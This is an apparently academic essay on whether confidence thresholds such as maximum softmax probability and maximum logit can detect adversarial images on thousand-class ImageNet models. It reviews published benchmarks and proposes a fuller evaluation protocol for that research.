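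### When the largest logit works better

When similar classes split the probability among themselves, a detector can use the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this for recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

The Persian cat photograph has a maximum logit of 12 but a confidence of only 50.5%. Suppose an unfamiliar texture gets a logit of 6 for one class and −4 for the other 999. Its confidence is 95.7%, because no other class has a logit close to 6. The cat is therefore more suspicious than the texture when judged by maximum softmax probability, but less suspicious when judged by maximum logit.

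Hendrycks and colleagues tested both scores on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% |
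| Places365 | Average of five sets | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 90.08% | 90.22% |

The difference is negligible on CIFAR-10, so an experiment on ten classes would have missed it.

The ImageNet results contain one apparent exception. On images whose pixel values are each randomly 1 or −1, the paper reports an AUROC of 89% for maximum softmax and 79% for the maximum logit. But it also reports a false positive rate of 4% at a true positive rate of 95% for the maximum logit, which would make its AUROC at least 91%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the exception is weak evidence.

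None of these images came from an attacker. A texture gets a low winning logit because the network hasn't learned to respond to it, whereas an attacker chooses changes that raise the logit of a wrong class. An advantage on unfamiliar inputs is therefore very weak evidence of an advantage on adversarial ones.

### Tests on attacked thousand-class models

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors on adversarial images. The detectors, which included maximum softmax probability and maximum logit, were designed to flag unfamiliar inputs. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, another ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for all thousand classes of ImageNet.

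PGD and FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. "Patch PGD" in the table could change only the pixels in one randomly placed square, but by any amount. All the figures are AUROCs.

| Attack | Softmax, CIFAR-10 | Softmax, CIFAR-100 | Softmax, ImageNet | Logit, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 86.9% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| FGSM | 81.1% | 85.1% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
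| Patch PGD | 74.7% | 66.2% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 43.6% | 27.0% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

(The paper also has columns for a 200-class ImageNet subset and for a Swin Transformer on the full dataset. Those two columns are identical throughout, which must be an error, so they are left out here.)

Maximum softmax did far worse than chance against PGD on ImageNet, with the model more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one in about 96% of pairs. PGD still produced very confident mistakes, even though it had half the pixel budget it had on CIFAR-10 and a thousand classes could draw probability away from the wrong class it chose. The low confidence that worried Wiyatno and colleagues affects clean images, on which the model is usually less confident than on the attacked ones.

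The maximum logit did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.1%. The opposite rule, which rejects unusually large logits, would be nearly perfect on the same images, with an AUROC of 99.9%, but an attacker who stops sooner would avoid it.

DeepFool is the fairer test of how the number of classes affects a confidence threshold, since it is designed to stop just past the decision boundary. The detector's AUROC against DeepFool falls from 86.9% with 10 classes to 65.9% with 100 and 60.8% with 1,000. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, the detector catches about 60% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100.

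The drop in AUROC tracks accuracy more closely than it tracks the number of classes. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the number of classes grows tenfold, accuracy falls from 95.3% to 77.2%, and AUROC falls by 21 points. From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, the number of classes grows tenfold again, but accuracy falls only to 76.2% and AUROC falls by only 5 points. Three datasets are too few to establish the cause, especially since the ImageNet network and image size also differ. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if difficult clean images lowered AUROC more than the number of classes did.

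The AUROC of 60.8% for DeepFool on ImageNet is oddly low, though. An image at the boundary has a confidence of at most 50%. If every DeepFool image were there, at least 39% of clean images would have to score 50% or less to produce that AUROC, which seems like a lot for this network. SafetyNet's ratio rule also caught 95.5% of DeepFool images on ImageNet while rejecting 11% of clean ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 85%. The ratio uses only the top two classes, which may have helped. But some of Lorenz and colleagues' DeepFool images probably also ended up well past the boundary.

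The test most relevant to the C&W attack is by Bahat and colleagues, who attacked 5,000 ImageNet images on Inception-ResNet-v2 with kappa at 0 and at 8, and tried to detect the results with maximum softmax probability. Raising kappa to 8 hardly increased the distortion but made detection significantly worse. On CIFAR-10, where they tried more values of kappa, detection eventually fell to chance or below. Their paper appeared in February 2019, the same year as the survey that called the ImageNet evaluation incomplete.

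A margin of 8 guarantees 99.7% confidence with ten classes but only 75% with a thousand. More classes can therefore force an attacker to aim for a wider margin. This would help the defender if clean images stayed above 90%, but many ImageNet models average around 80% confidence on clean images, so a 90% threshold would reject a large share of them.

Bahat and colleagues' own detector gives another example of how irrelevant classes affect a softmax score. It flips the image horizontally and measures the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after. At the usual temperature, with the detector set to a 1% false positive rate, an adaptive attacker evaded it on 100% of ImageNet images with changes too slight to see. Lowering the temperature to 0.12 cut the evasion rate to 53% and more than quadrupled the average distortion. Bahat and colleagues explain that a low temperature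 concentrates the comparison on the top few classes. That may be right, but lowering the temperature also multiplies the logits by about eight, which may have hampered the attacker's search, as large logits did on the defensively distilled networks. A better search might lower the distortion again.

The newest baseline result, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), suggests the opposite. The paper tests maximum softmax probability on models that compare an image with short captions, such as "a photo of a" followed by each class name. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method's AUROC against PGD was between 89.4% and 99.4% for three models. On another dataset in the same comparison, it was between 67% and 78%.

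PGD evidently made these models less confident. The AUROC for an attack with the same name can thus go from 4% to 99% when the model, attack settings and dataset change. None of these figures is a failure rate under an attack that looks for the most confident wrong class. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, which also tests uncertainty scores against PGD, acknowledges that an attacker could constrain the score during the search and make such detection useless.

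### Why smaller sets of ImageNet classes aren't enough

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including palace, bee and modem. They kept only the ten matching logits of a VGG16 network and applied the softmax to those. Using ten classes saved computing time and avoided very similar classes, which they thought would make the attacker's task too easy.

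The choice was reasonable because the aim was to see whether detection worked on larger photographs. The detector, a small network trained to recognize attacks, was right at least 85% of the time in every attack setting but one, where it did no better than chance.

However, the choice removes most of what makes ImageNet difficult for a confidence threshold. The Persian cat photograph with logits of 12, 11.5 and 11 had a confidence of 50.5% with all thousand classes. With the other breeds gone and the nine other classes at logits of 0, its confidence is 99.99%. To change the label, the attacker now has to overcome a lead of 12 instead of the 0.5 on the full network. A good result on these ten classes would show that a threshold works on large photographs of things that look nothing alike.

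The test set also had only 500 images, so at a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold would depend on about five of them.

Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, is closer to full ImageNet. But it shrinks the photographs and leaves out four-fifths of the classes, which may include many of those most easily confused with an image's correct class. A detector could do well on Tiny ImageNet and still reject too many clean images on the full dataset.

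In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny ImageNet only to test their pixel-pattern detector, which had an AUROC of 100% against FGSM and 92.4% against an iterative attack. They did not try to evade that detector on Tiny ImageNet, because the attack code they had borrowed for it was hard to adapt. They tried to evade the softmax detector only on CIFAR-10, so the resulting distortions and success rates apply to ten classes.

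## What would a sufficient ImageNet evaluation contain?

No experiment can show that every possible attack on a detector will fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a long checklist for testing defenses, but they call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy them all. A sufficient test can therefore only settle the doubts about a confidence threshold for named models and a stated limit on the attacker. An attack can fail because its search was poor, so much of the work in a good protocol is checking the attacks.

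Rows marked "proposal" go beyond published guidance.

| Part of the test | What to run or report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker who knows the model, the detector and the threshold, with stated limits on the change | Carlini and colleagues |
| Models | All 1,000 classes, at least two architectures, each trained in several ways | Proposal |
| Early stopping | An attack that ends at the first wrong label, with several step sizes | Proposal |
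| Demanded margin | C&W with kappa from 0 to 16 | Proposal |
| Matched confidence | Wrong answers with the same spread of confidence as clean images | Proposal, adapted from Tramèr and colleagues' logit matching |
| Maximum confidence | The most confident wrong answer within each budget | Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot |
| Attack checks | More steps, more starting points, larger budgets, attacks without gradients | Carlini and colleagues |
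| Clean images | Accuracy and a full ROC curve | Carlini and colleagues |
| Detection rate | At false positive rates of 1% and 5% | Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors asks for 1% |
| Separate counts | Natural errors, and attacks that push the right class out of the top five | Proposal |
| Sample | 5,000 attacked images, with error margins | Proposal |

Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The threshold's value fails the second condition, because an attacker can submit images of varying confidence and see which ones the system rejects.

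### Models

Off-the-shelf models usually differ in both architecture and training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference affects detection. It would be better to train both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer three ways: with standard training, with label smoothing or mixup, and with adversarial training.

An extra experiment that takes little compute could separate the possible causes of low confidence. The researcher attacks each image with an unrelated class as the target, then saves all thousand logits for the clean and attacked versions. Deleting the 900 smallest logits for each image and recomputing the softmax shows how much the probability scattered across unlikely classes lowers confidence. Deleting the logits of classes similar to the correct one instead, such as the other breeds when the image shows a cat, shows how much those classes lower it. Both tests keep the network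 and images the same, unlike a comparison of ImageNet with CIFAR-10.

### Four attacks with different purposes

The early-stopping attack must take very small steps because it measures how uncertain the classifier is when the label first flips. Carlini and Wagner flipped Inception v3's labels on ImageNet with an average L-infinity change of 0.004, which is about one brightness level out of 255, so even a step of one level could overshoot the boundary. The researcher should try steps from a tenth of a level up to several levels, and record both the confidence and the margin at each step size.

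Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and they call resisting such an attacker a bare minimum. The early-stopping test still helps explain when low confidence occurs.

The sweep of kappa shows how much more the attacker must change an image for each extra unit of margin. It should go past 9, because with a thousand classes the margin must be about 9.1 to guarantee 90% confidence. Bahat and colleagues' ImageNet test stopped at 8.

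For the matched attack, the researcher draws a confidence at random from the clean images and searches for a perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer with that confidence. If the attack succeeds on every image, the adversarial and clean confidences have the same distribution, and any detector that uses confidence alone gets an AUROC of 50%. The useful measurements are then how many images the attack fails on and how much it has to change the others. This attack also tests detectors that reject unusually high confidence, whereas an attack with a large kappa would trigger them.

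The maximum-confidence attack measures the failure rate directly, but ImageNet's thousand classes make it computationally demanding. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. With ten starts and 1,000 steps towards each of the 999 wrong classes, the attack needs about ten million gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner saved time in their ImageNet tests by sampling 100 target classes at random, but such a sample includes the most vulnerable class only about one time in ten. A better search would make a short run towards every wrong class, then longer runs towards the ten most promising. Running the full search on perhaps 50 images would show how often those ten leave out the most vulnerable class.

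The perturbation budgets should start low. Carlini and Wagner reached a random target class on ImageNet with an average L-infinity change of 0.006, and the common budget of 4/255 is about 2.6 times that. By the straight-line estimate, moving an image twice its distance to the boundary gives the wrong class as much confidence as the right class had. An ordinary network may therefore fail on nearly every image at 4/255, and any benefit from a confidence threshold would show only at 1/255 or 2/255.

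### Running a sparse attack on ImageNet

Unmodified JSMA is too slow to run on ImageNet. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and JSMA scores every pair of them at each step. An ImageNet image therefore has about 11.3 billion pairs, compared with about 307,000 for an MNIST digit. At a billion pairs a second, each step would take 11 seconds, and a 200-step attack on 5,000 images would take more than four months.

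Carlini and Wagner estimate that JSMA's search over pairs of pixels takes 2^36 operations per step on Inception v3. When they dropped the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image. That 0% success rate reflects the amount of computation the search requires and doesn't show that ImageNet models resist changes to a small number of pixels.

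The computation they describe as inherent comes from checking every pair, which is unnecessary. Suppose brightening pixel A raises the target's logit by 4 and lowers the others by 3, while brightening pixel B raises the target's by 2 and lowers the others by 1. Any eligible pair that contains B but not A gets a better score if A replaces B. The best pair therefore can't contain a pixel that two or more others beat on both counts. If the two effects were independent across pixels, about two dozen of the 150,528 values would remain, and only a few hundred pairs would need checking.

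The version of JSMA that uses probabilities needs no pair search. Probabilities sum to one, so the other classes together lose whatever the target gains, and β equals −α. The best pair is then the two values with the largest α. These proposed shortcuts would only make the search faster. JSMA might still fail on ImageNet for other reasons, such as vanishing gradients.

Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack already works at this scale. It starts with every pixel available, runs their L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On Inception v3 it succeeded on all 1,000 images they tried:

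| Target | Average pixels changed | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 48 | 0.05% |
| Random class | 410 | 0.5% |
| Least likely class | 5,200 | 5.8% |

The attack is slow on ImageNet, but its inner step has the kappa setting, so it can also find sparse changes that produce high confidence. PGD confined to a small patch, which Lorenz and colleagues used, is faster when the changed pixels can all be in one place.

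### Checking that the attacks work

Most of Carlini and colleagues' checks look for results that a working attack couldn't produce:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. They say that gradient attacks on ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate. The CCAT results fail a similar check, since L2 attacks did worse than L-infinity attacks whose every change they could have made.
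- Attacks without gradients should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail. If they often do, the defense is probably hiding its gradients.
- An unlimited attack should always succeed.

For a confidence detector, the last check means the rate of accepted errors should reach 100% as the budget grows. If it levels off at 70%, the search is failing to find errors that the detector would accept.

### What to measure

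Carlini and colleagues ask for an ROC curve from any defense that rejects inputs. Many papers reduce the curve to its area, the AUROC, and that can hide large differences. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested five detectors against groups of attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Against an attack that rotates and shifts CIFAR-10 images, two of the detectors had nearly the same AUROC:

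| Detector | AUROC | Clean images rejected when catching 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NSS (pixel statistics) | 88.5% | 38.8% |
| LID (distances to neighbouring examples) | 88.0% | 58.1% |

Neither would be usable at that setting, but LID would reject half as many clean images again as NSS.

The problem with precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, is that both depend on what share of the test images the researcher makes adversarial. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and rejects 2% of clean images. If half of the test images are adversarial, 98% of its alarms are correct. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, only 4% of its alarms are correct.

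The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate avoids this dependence. A sufficient evaluation would set the threshold on one group of clean images and measure false positives on another. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does the first part, choosing its threshold on a separate clean set with a target false positive rate of 2%. It would also be worth measuring how often the detector rejects noisy and blurred photographs, since Carlini and colleagues point out that some systems must classify simple noisy inputs correctly.

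Like AUROC, the detection rate leaves out failed attacks, so the protocol also needs the share of all images that end as accepted errors, at every threshold. In MEAD, Granese and colleagues count an image as detected only if the detector catches every successful attack on it. This is a good worst-case rule, but adding an attack can still improve the detector's score. If the new attack is the only one that fools the classifier on some image, and the detector catches it, that image is added to the count as detected. By contrast, adding an attack can never lower the share of accepted errors among all images.

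A sufficient evaluation would count the network's natural errors separately from those an attacker causes. Carlini and Wagner attacked only ImageNet photographs that the network initially labelled correctly, because including images it already mislabelled would have made their easiest attacks look too successful. But a detector may also accept wrong labels on those excluded images. Suppose a model mislabels 1,000 of 5,000 clean images, and 600 of these pass the detector's confidence threshold. Under attack, 900 of the 1,000 pass with a wrong label, along with 1,000 of the other 4,000. The failure rate under attack is 25% on images the model originally labelled correctly and 38% on all images, but 12% of all images already failed without an attacker. If a paper gives only one of these figures, readers can't easily tell how much the attacker added.

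Counting top-five successes would show whether the detector mostly catches confusions between similar classes. Lu and colleagues' ratio rule, for example, caught a much smaller share of DeepFool images when the attack had to push them out of the original top five classes.

### How many images

A small sample leaves the failure rate uncertain even if the attack is perfect. For a true rate p and n independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±1.96√(p(1−p)/n).

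| True rate | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.6 points | ±0.3 | ±0.1 |
| 5% | ±1.4 | ±0.6 | ±0.2 |
| 50% | ±3.1 | ±1.4 | ±0.4 |

With 1,000 images, a detector with a true false positive rate of 5% could easily appear to have a rate of 4% or 6%. If the researcher also sets the threshold on a different 1,000 images, the two errors combine to about ±1.9 points. Testing clean images takes little compute, so the evaluation might as well use all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, half to set the threshold and half to measure the false positive rate. Attacks take far more compute, and 5,000 attacked images seem a reasonable compromise.

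An attack that never succeeds on 1,000 images could still have a true success rate of 0.3%. This margin accounts only for the choice of images, not for a weak search, which can lower the measured success rate by much more.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison that includes both JSMA and high-confidence attacks. It covers eight detectors and four datasets, the largest being Tiny ImageNet with 200 classes. None of the eight detectors is a plain confidence threshold. The closest is probably SFAD, introduced in *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021). SFAD trains small classifiers on the network's late layers and rejects an image if their confidence is low, if a learned measure of uncertainty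 is too high, or if their prediction differs from the network's.

SFAD's results on Tiny ImageNet show the pattern one would expect from a detector that looks for low confidence:

| Images | Rejected by SFAD |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.4% |
| JSMA | 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 72.3% |
| High-confidence C&W, smaller setting | 42.9% |
| High-confidence C&W, larger setting | 33.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 7.6% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 5.9% |

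The detector catches almost every JSMA image but flags PGD images less often than clean ones. Its average detection rate over 17 attacks that use the network's gradients is 35.5%, but this figure depends more on the choice of attacks than on the detector. Ten of the 17 are versions of PGD or BIM, two attacks that Carlini and colleagues call nearly identical.

The eight detectors' detection rates aren't comparable with one another either, because the detectors rejected different shares of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, one rejected 0.9% and another about 22%. None of the attackers knew about the detector, and some of the attacks were weak. For example, the smaller setting of high-confidence C&W lowered the Tiny ImageNet classifier's accuracy only from 65% to 39%.

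Recent papers fill some of these gaps. *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each rival detector through that detector's own score and reports detection at a 5% false positive rate, but it tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses several networks on ImageNet and distinguishes attackers with limited knowledge from those with perfect knowledge. *Protego* (2025) tests three vision transformers on the ImageNet validation set.

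*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) runs six attacks on ImageNet but leaves out one rival detector because training it at that scale would require too many resources. A confidence threshold needs no training, so that reason doesn't justify leaving it out of such comparisons. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses four attacks on the CIFAR datasets and one, Diff-PGD, on ImageNet. *USAD* (2026) includes ImageNet but makes one decision per batch of images, for example 50 at a time, so it doesn't identify which image to reject.

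The table compares these tests with the protocol. The last column gives only the gaps that matter for a plain confidence threshold.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bahat and colleagues | Plain confidence on 5,000 ImageNet images, kappa at 0 and 8 | One ImageNet network, no search for maximum confidence |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Plain confidence and largest logit on all 1,000 classes | Attacks not aimed at the detector |
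| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Eight detectors, JSMA, high-confidence C&W | At most 200 classes, unmatched false positive rates, unaware attackers |
| Granese and colleagues | Worst attack for each image | No ImageNet, unaware attackers |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | Several ImageNet networks, two levels of attacker knowledge | Adaptive attacks aimed at a different score |
| *Protego* | Three vision transformers on ImageNet | AUROC instead of a fixed false positive rate |
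| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | Six attacks on ImageNet | One ImageNet network, no plain threshold among the rivals |
| *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* | ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets | One attack on ImageNet |
| *USAD* | ImageNet under L-infinity and L2 attacks | Judges batches |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | Three models, attacks absent from training, a detector-aware test | At most 200 classes |
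| *Learning to Verify* | Each detector attacked through its own score | No ImageNet |

Bahat et al. and Lorenz et al. come closest to a sufficient evaluation because both measured plain confidence on thousand-class models. A researcher could extend either experiment using existing methods, by adding the maximum-confidence search at several budgets and counting accepted errors at each threshold.
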